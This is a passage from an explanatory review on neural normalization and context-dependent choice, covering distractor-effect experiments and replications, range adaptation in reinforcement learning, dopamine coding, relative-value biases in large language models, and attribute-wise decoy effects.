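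The researchers measured relative accuracy, which is the share of choices that went to the best option, counting only trials on which a person took one of the two best. If someone takes the best snack 60 times, the second best 20 times and the third 20 times, relative accuracy is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Absolute accuracy, the share of all choices that went to the best snack, is 60%. Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns relative accuracy, because a good third option can reasonably attract some choices.

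Louie, Khaw and Glimcher found that relative accuracy fell as the third snack became more valuable. Monkeys choosing among three rewards showed the same pattern. Both results matched the prediction from division, and they appeared to connect the suppression in LIP to a mistake people make.

A year later, Bolton Chau and colleagues reported a positive effect. Their options were gambles drawn as rectangles, whose color showed the size of the reward and whose orientation showed the probability of winning. Three rectangles appeared, and after a tenth of a second the display marked one as unavailable. People then had 1.5 seconds to choose between the other two. They were more accurate when the unavailable gamble was a good one. Chau and colleagues explained this with a model in which groups of neurons, one for each option, inhibit one another through a shared pool of cells. A valuable third option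 increases the inhibition and slows the decision, which leaves more time for random noise to average out.

### Two failures to replicate

*Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* (Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp, 2018) repeated the gambling task in four experiments with 147 people. It found no positive effect on relative accuracy, and its reanalysis of the 2014 data suggested that the original result was a statistical artifact. But good third options reduced absolute accuracy. In the first experiment, with 31 people, this effect was large, with a Cohen's d (the average effect divided by its spread across people) of 0.92. The effect on relative accuracy was 0.25, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

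Some people tried to choose the unavailable gamble when it was valuable, and others ran out of time. Gluth and colleagues think valuable things attract attention even when they are irrelevant to the task. In an experiment with 23 people and an eye tracker, the time people spent looking at the unavailable gamble accounted for all of its effect on absolute accuracy. In another experiment, extending the time limit from 1.5 to 6 seconds reduced choices of the unavailable gamble from 5.8% of trials to 0.9%. These errors reduce absolute accuracy, but they don't violate the independence principle, because the preference between the two available gambles stays the same.

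Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020) then repeated the snack experiment in *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives*. They registered their plan in advance and tested 102 people, more than twice the original number, then another 37 with an eye tracker. They used a regression to estimate how each snack's value affected relative accuracy. In the larger group, the average coefficient was 1.11 for the best snack, −0.81 for the second best and −0.01 for the third. In the eye-tracking group, the coefficient for the third snack was −0.02, and a Bayesian version of the analysis favored no effect over some effect by a factor of 158.

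A null result is informative only if the experiment could have found the effect. Gluth and colleagues simulated their larger experiment 1,000 times with choosers who used divisive normalization, and their main tests detected it in 85% to 87% of the simulations. However, the simulated choosers normalized at full strength, and the tests would have been more likely to miss a weaker form, in which the divisor has a larger constant or gives less weight to the other options.

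They also criticized the 2013 study for measuring the third snack's value as a ratio to the average value of the other two. Suppose the third snack is worth $1. For the ratio to be 0.8, the other two must add up to $2.50. Both must be worth more than $1, so they can differ by at most 50 cents. For the ratio to be 0.4, they must add up to $5 and can differ by up to $3. Choices with high ratios therefore tend to be harder, and people make more mistakes on hard choices whatever the third snack is worth. When Gluth and colleagues simulated choosers who did not normalize, comparing high ratios with low ones falsely indicated an effect in 27% of cases. Including the ratio in a regression along with the values of the other two snacks mostly avoided the problem.

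Pooling everyone's choices into a single analysis caused other errors. One person in the replication gave a value of zero to all but two of the third options and chose the best snack 95% of the time. Including this person in a pooled analysis was enough to produce a significant negative effect, because low-value third options then appeared to go with accurate choices. A pooled analysis of the eye-tracking group found a significant positive effect. Kenway Louie, the first author of the 2013 study, requested several further analyses, and none supported normalization. In one, relative accuracy was 70.3% with a high-value third snack and 70.4% with a low-value one.

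Webb, Glimcher and Louie disputed the conclusion in a response, *Divisive normalization does influence decisions with multiple alternatives* (2020). Gluth's group replied by fitting the normalization model again, this time allowing the weight on the summed values to be negative. Division reduces an option's output only if that weight is positive, and very few people in the eye-tracking experiment had a positive estimate. The replication is better evidence than the original study because it had a larger sample and a registered plan. It makes a strong, general negative effect in snack choices unlikely, although some people may still show one.

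### Attempts at reconciliation

An average close to zero could also result from two effects that cancel out. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* (Chau, Law and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model in which two processes run side by side, one using division and the other mutual inhibition, and the first to finish determines the choice. In this model, a valuable third option helps when the two main options are close in value and hurts when they are far apart. Chau and colleagues found this pattern in gambling data from three laboratories, including data from one of the experiments in which Gluth's group had found no positive effect.

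Cao and Tsetsos, in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* (2022), questioned whether the third option was causing the pattern. These studies usually score a gamble by multiplying the size of the reward by its probability, but many people seem to do something closer to adding them. Suppose both attributes are on a scale from 0 to 1, and one gamble has a size of 0.9 and a probability of 0.2, while another has a size of 0.5 and a probability of 0.4. Multiplying gives 0.18 and 0.20, so the second gamble is better. Adding gives 1.1 and 0.9, so a person who adds will choose the first, and the analysis will count this as an error. If pairs like this appear more often with poor third gambles, good third gambles will seem to improve accuracy.

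Trials with only two gambles can be used to test whether the effect of a third gamble comes from seeing it. Researchers assign each of these trials the third gamble from a matching trial, although nobody saw it there, and run the same analysis. Wong, Bongioanni and colleagues (2024) did this in *Distractor effects in decision making are related to the individual’s style*, with data from 144 people in three laboratories. The coefficient for the third gamble's relative value was 0.084 when the gamble was on the screen and 0.069 when it was not, a difference that was not significant. So most of the average positive effect in these data did not come from seeing the third gamble.

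Wong and colleagues argue that the average hides differences between people. They used the two-gamble trials to estimate how far each person multiplied or added, then measured how much the third gamble changed that person's choices. The effect was positive (0.105) among the 71 people who multiplied more, and negative (−0.073) among the 73 who leaned toward adding. It was sensible to estimate style from separate trials, but the negative effect was only just significant (p = 0.044), and the correlation between style and effect, 0.28, accounts for about 8% of the variation between people. The finding should be tested on new participants, because the data had already been analysed several times.

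Disrupting the parietal cortex gives more direct evidence about the mechanism. In *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making*, Kohl, Wong and colleagues (2023) applied magnetic pulses to the scalps of 31 people doing the gambling task, to disrupt a parietal area. If that area carries out the division, disrupting it should weaken the negative effect and leave the positive one. Good third gambles became more helpful when the researchers stimulated this area, but not when they stimulated a nearby visual area. This happened only when the third gamble was on the side of the screen opposite the stimulation, which makes sense because each half of the parietal cortex mostly represents the opposite side of space. The size of the change is uncertain, since the key interaction was only just significant (p = 0.044).

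Shen and colleagues (2025) keep division as the only mechanism and explain the different results by where noise enters the decision. If the noise is in the values before the division (early noise), dividing by a shared total shrinks the noise and the gap between the values by the same factor, so it doesn't change which option comes out ahead. If the noise enters after the division (late noise), the smaller gap leads to more errors.

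Early noise can also produce a positive effect. When people mistakenly prefer the second-best option, it is usually because noise has made the best one look poor. On those trials a good third option will often look better than both, and choosing it removes the trial from the calculation of relative accuracy. Mistakes therefore drop out more often than correct choices. In human experiments, Shen and colleagues varied early noise by making the options' values uncertain and late noise by limiting the time to decide, and the two changes pushed the effect in opposite directions. This could explain why results differ between tasks, but time pressure may not be enough on its own. People in Gluth and colleagues' gambling task had only 1.5 seconds to choose, and their relative accuracy showed no clear effect.

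### Learned values or present options

In all these explanations, the third option matters because it is present when a person chooses. It could also distort the values of the other options earlier, while the person is learning them. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos designed their experiment to separate the two possibilities, and tested 30 people in a laboratory and 68 online.

In each of 48 short blocks, a person learned the values of three colored coins. Clicking on a coin revealed a cloud of moving dots for three-quarters of a second, and the number of dots was the coin's value. The best coin was worth 50 or 55, the second best was worth 5 less, and the third was worth 18 or 40. After seeing each coin three times, the person estimated all three values. The person then made 24 choices, half among all three coins and half between two. If the presence of the third coin distorts choice, relative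 accuracy should depend on that coin's value only when all three are on the screen. If the distortion arises during learning, it should already appear in the estimates and persist when the third coin is absent.

People estimated lower values for both of the better coins when the third was worth 40, with effect sizes of 0.66 for the best coin and 0.42 for the second best across both groups. Division predicts this reduction, but the researchers' version of range normalization, which divides by one plus the range without first subtracting the lowest value, predicts that both estimates will rise.

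The estimated gap between the two better coins changed much less. It shrank slightly overall (an effect size of 0.21, p = 0.044), but only the online group contributed to this. Neither the third coin's value nor its presence had a detectable average effect on choices. The Bayesian analysis favored a model with no effects by about 9 to 1 over one in which the third coin's value mattered, and by about 5 to 1 over one in which its presence mattered. The laboratory group was too small to rule out modest effects, with only a 56% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.4, but the online group had a 90% chance.

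The effect again varied between people in ways the average did not show. Some became less accurate with the better third coin and others more accurate, and each person's effect was nearly the same whether or not the third coin was on the screen (the correlation was 0.90 in the laboratory and 0.92 online). This suggests that people carried distorted values from the learning phase into their choices. It does not rule out that the options present influence choices in other tasks. With only three coins to remember, people may have kept the third one in mind even when they could not see it, and someone choosing among unfamiliar gambles has no learned values to rely on.

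Neither formula explains lower estimates together with effects in both directions. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos propose that people repeatedly compare pairs of coins from memory, and that a coin's value is the number of comparisons it wins. A better third coin wins more often, so the other two win less often. If every pair is compared equally often, the second-best coin loses more wins than the best one does, because it is closer in value to the third, and the gap between the top two widens. If the second-best and third coins are rarely compared, that gap narrows. This model fit the choices better than either normalization rule, but it is also quite flexible, because the number of comparisons can be set separately for each pair.

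Learning might also explain the negative effect in the 2013 monkey experiment. Animals that see only the outcome of the option they choose will try a good third option more often than a poor one. When the third option is good, they therefore get less practice with the two best options and make more mistakes when choosing between them, even if their brains never divide anything. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos think this may have happened there, though they haven't shown that it did.

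### When division is efficient

Division may make close options harder to tell apart, but Glimcher (2022) argues that it comes close to transmitting the most information possible per spike. On this view, the brain saves energy but makes inconsistent choices as a result.

Bucher and Brandenburger (2022) proved that, when noise is low, divisive normalization is an efficient code if and only if the values in the environment follow a multivariate Pareto distribution. In such an environment, most values are small, a few are very large, and finding one valuable option makes it more likely that the others are valuable too. A fruit tree is a rough example, since one ripe fruit suggests that there are more. The total value of the options therefore indicates how rich the environment is, and dividing by it removes information that the options share. The shape of the distribution for which division is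 best depends on assumptions about how much energy neurons use to fire.

Division's efficiency in a Pareto environment does not show that choices in nature follow that distribution or that brains use division to choose snacks. Bucher and Brandenburger's own empirical evidence comes from natural images. The result also implies that the same code can waste capacity in other environments. For example, when an experimenter draws each option's value independently, the total adds no information about an option beyond its own value. Poor performance in that experiment would not show that division is a bad code for the conditions in which it evolved.

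It is well established that valuable alternatives suppress LIP neurons, and divisive normalization describes this suppression closely. The effects on behavior are much less certain. The largest direct test of the snack result found an average effect near zero, and studies that divide people or choices into groups report effects in both directions. A third option may still matter a good deal in particular tasks, especially when it draws attention or changes what people learn, but the recordings alone don't show the size or direction of the resulting errors.

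## People learning which option pays

People can often learn what an option is worth only by trying it, and later they have to rely on the value they stored. This differs from choosing between snacks, where people already know roughly what they like, and from the gambles in the last section, where the stakes were shown on the screen. Researchers study this kind of learning with a two-phase task. In the learning phase, a person chooses repeatedly within fixed groups of two or three abstract symbols and sees the payoffs. In the transfer test, the researchers pair symbols from different groups and ask which is worth more, usually without showing payoffs. Without feedback, people can't learn anything new, so their choices reflect the values they stored earlier.

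Most models of the learning phase use the same update. After each outcome R, the learner moves the stored value Q a fraction α of the way toward it:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha\,(R - Q)$$

The difference R − Q is the prediction error. Over many trials, Q settles near the average outcome, or near the average rescaled outcome if the learner rescales each outcome before updating. With range normalization, an option that pays 50 scores 1.0 in a group whose payoffs run from 14 to 50, but 0.5 in a group whose payoffs run from 14 to 86. In a transfer test between these two options, a learner who stores these scores will prefer the one from the first group, although both pay the same. That option will also tie with one that pays 86, because each was the best in its group.

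Rescaling keeps the options within each group in order, so it causes no errors when people choose within a group. Errors arise across groups because the learner remembers each option's rescaled score but not the range that produced it. Monkeys choosing between juices seem to avoid such errors through a downstream correction, but that correction only needs the current ranges, whereas a person in a transfer test would need to remember the range of every group.

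### Preferring 7.5 cents to 25

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (2018), found errors of this kind in 60 people playing for money. Each person learned four pairs of symbols. With one pair they could win €1 or nothing, and with another 10 cents or nothing. With the other two pairs they could lose those amounts or nothing. The better symbol in each pair gave the better outcome 75% of the time, and the worse symbol 25%. The table shows the values a learner would store for the four symbols in the winning pairs. Values learned from the raw outcomes are in euros.

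| Symbol | Raw | Fully rescaled | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins €1, 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wins €1, 25% of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wins 10 cents, 75% of the time | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Wins 10 cents, 25% of the time | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

In the transfer test, people chose the symbol worth 7.5 cents in 71% of the trials where it appeared, and the symbol worth 25 cents in only 41%. They also preferred the 7.5-cent symbol when the two appeared together. Even a symbol that could only lose money was chosen more often than one that could only win it. The losing symbol lost 10 cents a quarter of the time but had been the better one in its pair, while the winning symbol won 10 cents a quarter of the time but had been the worse one in its pair.

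The model that fit these choices best stores a mixture of the raw and rescaled outcomes:

$$R_{\text{stored}} = \omega\,R_{\text{rescaled}} + (1-\omega)\,R_{\text{raw}}$$

The weight ω ranges from 0 (no adaptation) to 1 (complete adaptation). The average estimate from the transfer test was 0.50, which is the weight used in the last column of the table. Any weight above about 0.26 gives the 7.5-cent symbol a higher value than the 25-cent one. People can therefore make this mistake while keeping much of the information about absolute amounts.

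Diminishing returns could also contribute, since winning €1 may feel less than ten times as good as winning 10 cents. A model based on this idea fit the learning phase about as well as the mixture but fit the transfer test worse.

### Better learning and worse transfer

Adaptation developed gradually. A model using raw outcomes predicted people's choices better than one using fully rescaled outcomes in the first 40 trials of a session, but the rescaled model predicted them better in the last 40. Adaptation was also stronger when people saw what the rejected symbol would have paid. The average weight in the transfer test was 0.34 in the experiment that showed only the chosen symbol's outcome, and 0.58 in the one that also showed the rejected symbol's outcome on half of the trials. People who realized that the symbols came in fixed pairs also tended to have higher weights.

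Rescaling helped people while they were learning. On the raw scale, the two symbols that could win 10 cents differ by only 5 cents on average, so someone whose choices are noisy would often pick the worse one. People did choose more accurately when €1 was at stake, but only by about 10 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 in the second, where rescaling was stronger. People who gave more weight to rescaled values tended to make more correct choices during learning (a correlation of 0.44) and fewer in the transfer test (−0.64). Bavard and colleagues estimated these weights from people's choices in the same task, so part of this pattern comes from the estimation method.

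Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021), in *Two sides of the same coin*, ran a better test by varying the learning conditions across eight versions of a similar task, with 100 people in each. The versions differed in whether people saw the outcomes of both symbols or only the chosen one, and in whether the pairs came in separate blocks or mixed together. Seeing both outcomes and learning one pair at a time make it easier to compare the symbols within a pair. These conditions improved learning, but they also increased adaptation and could worsen performance in the transfer test.

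Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalyzed these data. Across all eight versions, people chose the better symbol 69% of the time during learning and 62% of the time in the transfer test. But in one transfer pair, they chose the more valuable symbol only 42% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. That symbol was worth 2.5 points on average but had been the worse one in its original pair, while the other was worth 0.75 points and had been the better one in its pair.

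Accuracy on familiar choices is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has learned values that are useful elsewhere. A person can do better on the original pairs partly because their stored values have become more specific to those pairs.

### Why division failed

In eight experiments with 500 people in total, Bavard and Palminteri tested division against range normalization by varying the number of options in a group and the range of their payoffs. In the main design, people learned to choose among options in two pairs and two trios. Each group appeared 45 times, and people usually saw the outcomes of all its options. Each option's outcomes varied slightly around an average. The table shows how the two rules score the valuable options when the constant σ in the division formula is zero.

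| Average payoffs in the group | Option | Range normalization | Divisive normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| 14, 32 and 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| 14, 50 and 86 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 14 and 86 | 86 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| 14, 50 and 86 | 86 | 1.0 | 0.57 |

If people divided by the total, the best option in a trio should have seemed much worse than an equally good option from a pair. In the transfer test, people instead chose the best options from trios slightly more often than those from pairs. Versions of division with extra adjustable parameters also failed to reproduce people's choices. Range normalization did better. For example, it correctly predicted that people would like a 50-point option less if it had been in the middle of a wide range than at the top of a narrow one.

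The range rule was wrong in other ways. It gives the best option in every group a score of 1, but people chose the 86-point options more often than the best options from the narrow groups, so they had kept some information about absolute payoffs. The rule also places the middle option of each trio halfway between the other two, whereas people valued it almost as little as the worst one. To capture this, the researchers raised the range-normalized value to a power:

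$$R_{\text{stored}} = \left(\frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}\right)^{k}$$

The average estimate of k was 2.97, which turns a middle option's score of 0.5 into about 0.13. This nonlinear rule predicted the transfer choices better than any of the simpler ones.

People may have given middle options a low value because of how they perceive middling payoffs, or because they rarely chose those options during learning. Two further experiments, with 100 people each, tested the second possibility. In some trios, the best option was visible but unavailable on half or three-quarters of the trials, so people had to choose the middle option more often. They then valued it much more highly, roughly between the other two. The model could match this only with separate exponents for outcomes people received and outcomes they merely saw. The curve therefore depends partly on what people do, as well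 as on the payoffs.

These results are strong evidence against division in this kind of learning, but the coin experiment in the last section showed that range normalization doesn't fit every task either.

### A reward for choosing the best

Molinaro and Collins propose that people treat reaching a goal as a reward in itself. They give the example of someone who orders chocolate ice cream, their favorite of the two flavors a cart normally sells, and then discovers that the cart now has pistachio, which they like even more. The chocolate is as good as before, but the person has failed to get the best ice cream available. In the model, the stored outcome is

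$$R_{\text{stored}} = \omega\,g + (1-\omega)\,R_{\text{raw}}$$

where g is 1 if the person chose the best available option and 0 otherwise. In the 2018 task, this is mathematically equivalent to the mixture of raw and rescaled outcomes, so the same behavior could support either account.

No model consistently described the most people best in earlier data. In the 2021 data, the goal model best described about 34% of people and range adaptation best described 19%, with other models accounting for the rest. In the 2018 data, range adaptation was slightly ahead, 52% to 45%. The goal model led 50% to 39% in a third data set, from 75 people, most of whom had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder.

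Molinaro and Collins therefore designed an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results. Fifty people learned two trios of symbols, each with average payoffs of 14, 50 and 86. They chose sometimes from all three symbols in a trio and sometimes from only two. The middle symbol often appeared with just the worst one in the first trio, so choosing it counted as a success, but with just the best one in the second trio, so choosing it counted as a failure. Range normalization over the whole trio gives both middle symbols a score of 0.5, whereas the goal model gives the one in the first trio a higher value.

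In the transfer test, people chose the first middle symbol 57% of the times it appeared and the second one 36%. When the two appeared together, they chose the first 76% of the time. Their estimates of the payoffs averaged about 56 and 39, although both symbols paid 50. The researchers had registered these predictions in advance, and the result held in a second sample of 55 people.

Range adaptation could still explain the result if people treated each pair as a separate group. The first middle symbol would then be at the top of a range from 14 to 50, and the second at the bottom of a range from 50 to 86. To discourage this, the researchers ran another version with 50 people in which unavailable symbols and their outcomes stayed on the screen, and they got the same results. This makes the explanation less likely, but people may have ignored symbols they couldn't choose.

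The goal model could also explain Bavard and Palminteri's results for the middle options in a simple way. Choosing the middle option normally counts as a failure, which would keep its value low. When the best option is unavailable, choosing the middle one counts as a success, so its value should rise, as it did.

The two accounts imply that different information is lost. A range-normalized score shows how close an option came to the best one, while a goal bonus is the same whether the person missed the best option by 1 point or by 70. Both accounts still need some information about raw payoffs to match what people do.

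More recent models still use this kind of mixture. Hayes and Touchard (2026), in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, combine two range-normalized values. One gives an outcome's position within the range of the whole task, and the other gives its position within the range of the current trial. The first rescales every option in the same way and so preserves comparisons between groups, which means that only the second can produce the errors in the transfer test.

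Rats make similar errors. Bordeaux Neurocampus' *Humans and Rats* (2026) describes closely matched experiments in which people worked for money and rats for food. Both species preferred the better option from a poor pair to the worse option from a rich pair, even when the second gave rewards more often. The model that fit best compares each outcome with the average reward in its group. Subtracting a group average is also a standard step in training language models, though there it adjusts the training signal.

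### Dopamine neurons and the teaching signal

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more than usual when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Many neuroscientists therefore think these neurons signal a prediction error, which other parts of the brain use to update stored values. If these neurons rescale their responses, they change the prediction error that the brain learns from.

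Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz reported such rescaling in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons* (2005). Monkeys saw pictures that each predicted one of two equally likely amounts of liquid. The gap between the actual and expected amounts varied about tenfold across the pictures, but the neurons responded about equally to the larger amount in each pair. The neurons had therefore adjusted their sensitivity to the spread of rewards each picture predicted. With two equally likely amounts, the standard deviation is always half the range, so this result can't show whether the neurons use range normalization or standardization.

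Rescaling a prediction error doesn't have the same effect as rescaling a reward. Suppose the learner divides the error by the spread of rewards, s:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha\,\frac{R - Q}{s}$$

The average error is zero only when Q equals the average raw reward, so the learner eventually reaches the correct value whatever s is, and the spread affects only how long this takes. Values learned in a wide range might still be too low after short training, but the distortion would disappear with enough practice. But in the 2018 experiment, choices depended more on rescaled values as learning went on. To produce a lasting error, the brain would have to rescale the reward before subtracting the expectation, or distort the value at some other stage. So the 2005 result alone doesn't explain the mistakes in transfer tests.

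Human brain imaging suggests similar adaptation. *Adaptive coding occurs in object categorization* cites evidence that activity in the caudate, a region that receives dopamine signals, rises less steeply with reward when the range of rewards is wide. But Burke and colleagues reported in 2016 that value signals in people adapted only partially, which preserved information about whether an outcome was a gain or a loss. Partial adaptation would fit the behavior better than complete adaptation, since people in transfer tests also retain some information about absolute payoffs.

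### Language models with the payoffs in view

Language models make errors similar to people's even with every past payoff in front of them, so limited memory may not explain why people store relative values. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri ran the experiments for *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (2025) in March and April 2024. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B text versions of five tasks from human studies, including the 2018 task and one from Bavard and Palminteri.

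The options were slot machines named by letter. Before each choice, the prompt (the text given to the model) listed the outcomes of all the earlier learning rounds, so a model could have found the best machine by averaging each machine's outcomes. The experiment did not train the models further, so any learning came from reading this record. One version of the prompt listed only the outcomes, and a second version added comparisons, such as that one machine had paid 4 dollars more than the other. The table shows averages over all models and tasks.

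| Measure | Neutral record | Record with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in learning | 74.6% | 81.5% |
| Accuracy in transfer | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| Transfer choices of the option that had usually done better in its group | 69.8% | 82.9% |

The comparisons made learning more accurate and transfer less accurate, as full feedback can for people. The average loss in transfer was small, partly because the option that did better in its group was often also the more valuable one. Errors were larger when it was not. In one task with comparisons, three of the four models strongly preferred a machine that paid about $18, the better one in its pair, to one that paid about $33, the worse one in its pair. The effects varied by model. The comparisons slightly improved Llama 2's accuracy in transfer, and they did not improve GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in learning, which was already close to perfect in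 most tasks.

Hayes and colleagues fit the models' choices with a mixture of two range-normalized values, like the one Hayes and Touchard used for people. The average weight on the local value was 0.11 with the neutral record and 0.26 with comparisons. This measure is imperfect because a learner that gives more weight to outcomes confirming its earlier choices can show some of the same bias without rescaling anything. In one of the five tasks, learning models of that kind with absolute values usually described the choices best.

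The bias does not seem to require training a model to chat or follow instructions. Gemma 7B, which had no such training, chose the option that had done better in its pair 61% of the time with the neutral record and 91% of the time with comparisons. A perfect chooser would have done so 62.5% of the time. Adding comparisons also raised the share of units in the model's final hidden layer that tracked differences in relative value from 3% to 72%, and lowered the share that tracked differences in absolute value from 19% to 2%.

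In an earlier experiment, the same researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B to estimate, before choosing, how much money each machine would pay (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024, *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*). This removed the bias, and the models' choices followed absolute values almost perfectly. Asking the models to rate their feelings about each machine had little effect. Listing each outcome on a separate line, without the round numbers that linked the pairs, almost removed the bias in GPT-4 Turbo but not in Llama 2. The models always had the information needed for a correct choice, and their errors depended on how that information was presented and what they did before answering.

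Hayes and colleagues suggest that the bias may be stronger in more capable models, because they judged it strongest in GPT-4 Turbo, the most advanced model they tested. However, GPT-4 Turbo also had the highest accuracy in transfer (85%), and the estimated weights on relative value were similar across the four models. All four are much weaker than the models in use in late 2026. The main experiments also told the models to answer without explaining their choice, whereas many current models work through a problem before they answer. Estimating payoffs first reduced the bias, which is a reason to expect less of it from models that work through the problem, provided that they work out the absolute payoffs.

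## Rescaling each attribute separately

Webb, Glimcher and Louie point out in *The Normalization of Consumer Valuations* that dividing the overall values of the options by a shared total never puts a worse option ahead of a better one, whatever a third option is worth. Rescaling each component separately can put the worse option ahead, as in the earlier example of answers scored for correctness and format. The closest parallel in human behavior is a choice between options with several attributes.

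People seem to compare options attribute by attribute, even when they don't need to. In *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) showed 112 people two sequences of seven numbers, one pair of numbers at a time, and paid them for picking the sequence with the larger sum. The researchers changed which numbers appeared together without changing either sequence's total. People were most accurate when the paired numbers were close in size. If they had totaled each sequence separately, the pairing would have made no difference.

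### A decoy that breaks a tie

Suppose one apartment's size is worth 2 and its location 1, while another's size is worth 1 and its location 2. Both total 3. Each attribute has a range of 1, so after range normalization the first apartment scores 1 + 0 and the second 0 + 1, and they still tie.

Dean (2022), in *Choice Set Effects*, adds a third option worth (2, 0). It matches the first apartment in size and is worse in location, so nobody has a reason to choose it. But it doubles the range of location values, from 1 to 2, and leaves the range of size values unchanged. The first apartment's location is now halfway up the scale instead of at the bottom, so its score rises to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The second apartment still scores 1.0. The new option scores the same, although its raw total is a point lower.

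Psychologists call the added option a decoy. The attraction effect is the shift toward the option that beats the decoy on every attribute, or matches it on one and beats it on the rest. Researchers have found the effect with consumer goods, gambles and hypothetical job candidates, though Castillo found it to be about half as large as earlier studies had reported. It also depends on the kind of attribute. In experiments with thousands of people, *Preferential Attraction Effects with Visual Stimuli* (Brendl et al., 2023) found a robust effect for attributes with a magnitude, such as a bottle's volume, but the opposite effect for qualities such as color. Range normalization makes no prediction about colors, because they have no highest and lowest value.

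Range normalization also has the odd effect that when there are only two options and each is better on one attribute, they always tie, however unequal their advantages. For example, options worth (100, 1) and (1, 2) both score 1, although the first is 99 points ahead on one attribute and only one point behind on the other.

### A limited range for each attribute

Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, explain the attraction effect by the limited firing range of neurons. In their model, a separate group of neurons represents each attribute. Its firing rises in a straight line from a threshold, t, to a saturation point, s, and the next stage adds the groups' responses, each multiplied by a weight:

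$$V_A = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{a_k - t_k}{s_k - t_k}$$

Here a_k is option A's value on attribute k. When a new option appears, each group of neurons moves its threshold and saturation point to fit the new set of values. If the threshold moves exactly to the lowest value and the saturation point exactly to the highest, the result is range normalization. The model also allows the neurons to adjust only partway, which makes the decoy's effect smaller.

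The model predicts that distant decoys have larger effects. A closer decoy, worth (2, 0.5), would put the first apartment ahead by 0.33, compared with 0.5 for the decoy worth (2, 0). In an older theory by Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson, people add up each option's advantages over every other option. That theory predicts larger effects from close decoys.

To test this, Soltani and colleagues first found two gambles that each person liked about equally. One offered a 70% chance of $20, and the other a 30% chance of a larger amount that varied from person to person. The person then studied these two gambles and a third, the decoy, for eight seconds. On most trials the decoy then disappeared, and the person had two seconds to choose between the other two. Removing the decoy let the researchers test decoys that were better than one of the original gambles, because people would have chosen such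 a decoy if it had still been available.

People chose a gamble more often when the decoy was worse than it in both probability and amount, and less often when the decoy was better in both. Distant decoys had strong effects, while close ones had no detectable effect, as range normalization predicts. The experiment measured only choices, so it supports the model's arithmetic more directly than its account of neurons.

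The monkeys choosing between juices showed no comparable shift in their exchange rate when the ranges changed. Timing may matter here, because the range of each juice stayed the same for a whole block of trials, whereas Soltani and colleagues' model readjusts to every new set of gambles. A downstream correction that takes many trials to develop would be too slow to prevent a decoy effect.

A pure range rule also predicts that adding a second decoy inside the existing range will have no effect. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, added one and found that it significantly reduced the share of people choosing the target, the option the decoys should favor. One alternative, from *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019), adapts divisive normalization to attributes by comparing values in pairs, so that a value of a next to a value of b counts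 as a/(a + b). If an option's score is the sum of these fractions over all attributes and rivals, the two apartments score 2.50 and 2.33 with the first decoy present, so that decoy again favors the first apartment. Under this rule, however, a second decoy can change the scores without extending any range.

### Relative thinking and focusing

Economists have developed a more general version that doesn't depend on neurons. In Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, a person chooses the option with the highest value of

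$$U_N = \sum_k w(\Delta_k)\,u_k$$

where u_k is the option's true value on attribute k, Δ_k is the range of that attribute among the options, and w is a weight that falls as the range widens. A $5,000 difference in salary seems large when the jobs on offer pay between $108,000 and $113,000, and smaller when they pay between $68,000 and $153,000.

Bushong and colleagues also assume that the weight falls more slowly than the range grows, so w(Δ) × Δ still increases with Δ. This prevents the odd ties described above. With two options and two attributes, a relative thinker always chooses the option with the higher true value. Mistakes can occur only with a third option or attribute. Range normalization is the limiting case in which w(Δ) × Δ is constant and only proportions of the range matter.

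Kőszegi and Szeidl (2011), in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, assume the opposite, that a wider range increases an attribute's weight because people concentrate on the attributes in which their options differ most. Someone choosing between Los Angeles and Chicago might think mainly about the large difference in weather and neglect many smaller advantages of Chicago.

The table shows how these assumptions affect the apartments after the decoy appears. The relative-thinking row uses the weight w(Δ) = 0.5 + 0.5/Δ, and the focusing row uses a weight equal to the range.

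| Rule | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | Decoy (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Range normalization | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Relative thinking | 2.75 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Focusing | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Relative thinking favors the same apartment as range normalization but still ranks the decoy last. Focusing favors the other apartment because the decoy draws attention to location.

The two theories also disagree about whether an option is more attractive when its advantages are spread across attributes or concentrated in one. Options worth (2, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 5) have the same total. A focuser prefers the second, while a relative thinker prefers the first because each point counts for more in a moderate advantage than in a large one. Range normalization gives them scores of 2 and 1, because each advantage covers the whole range of its attribute and so counts as one. Similarly, an engineer who splits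 one score in a composite reward into two and rescales each part separately may double that score's influence without intending to.

### Higher prices that lead to more purchases

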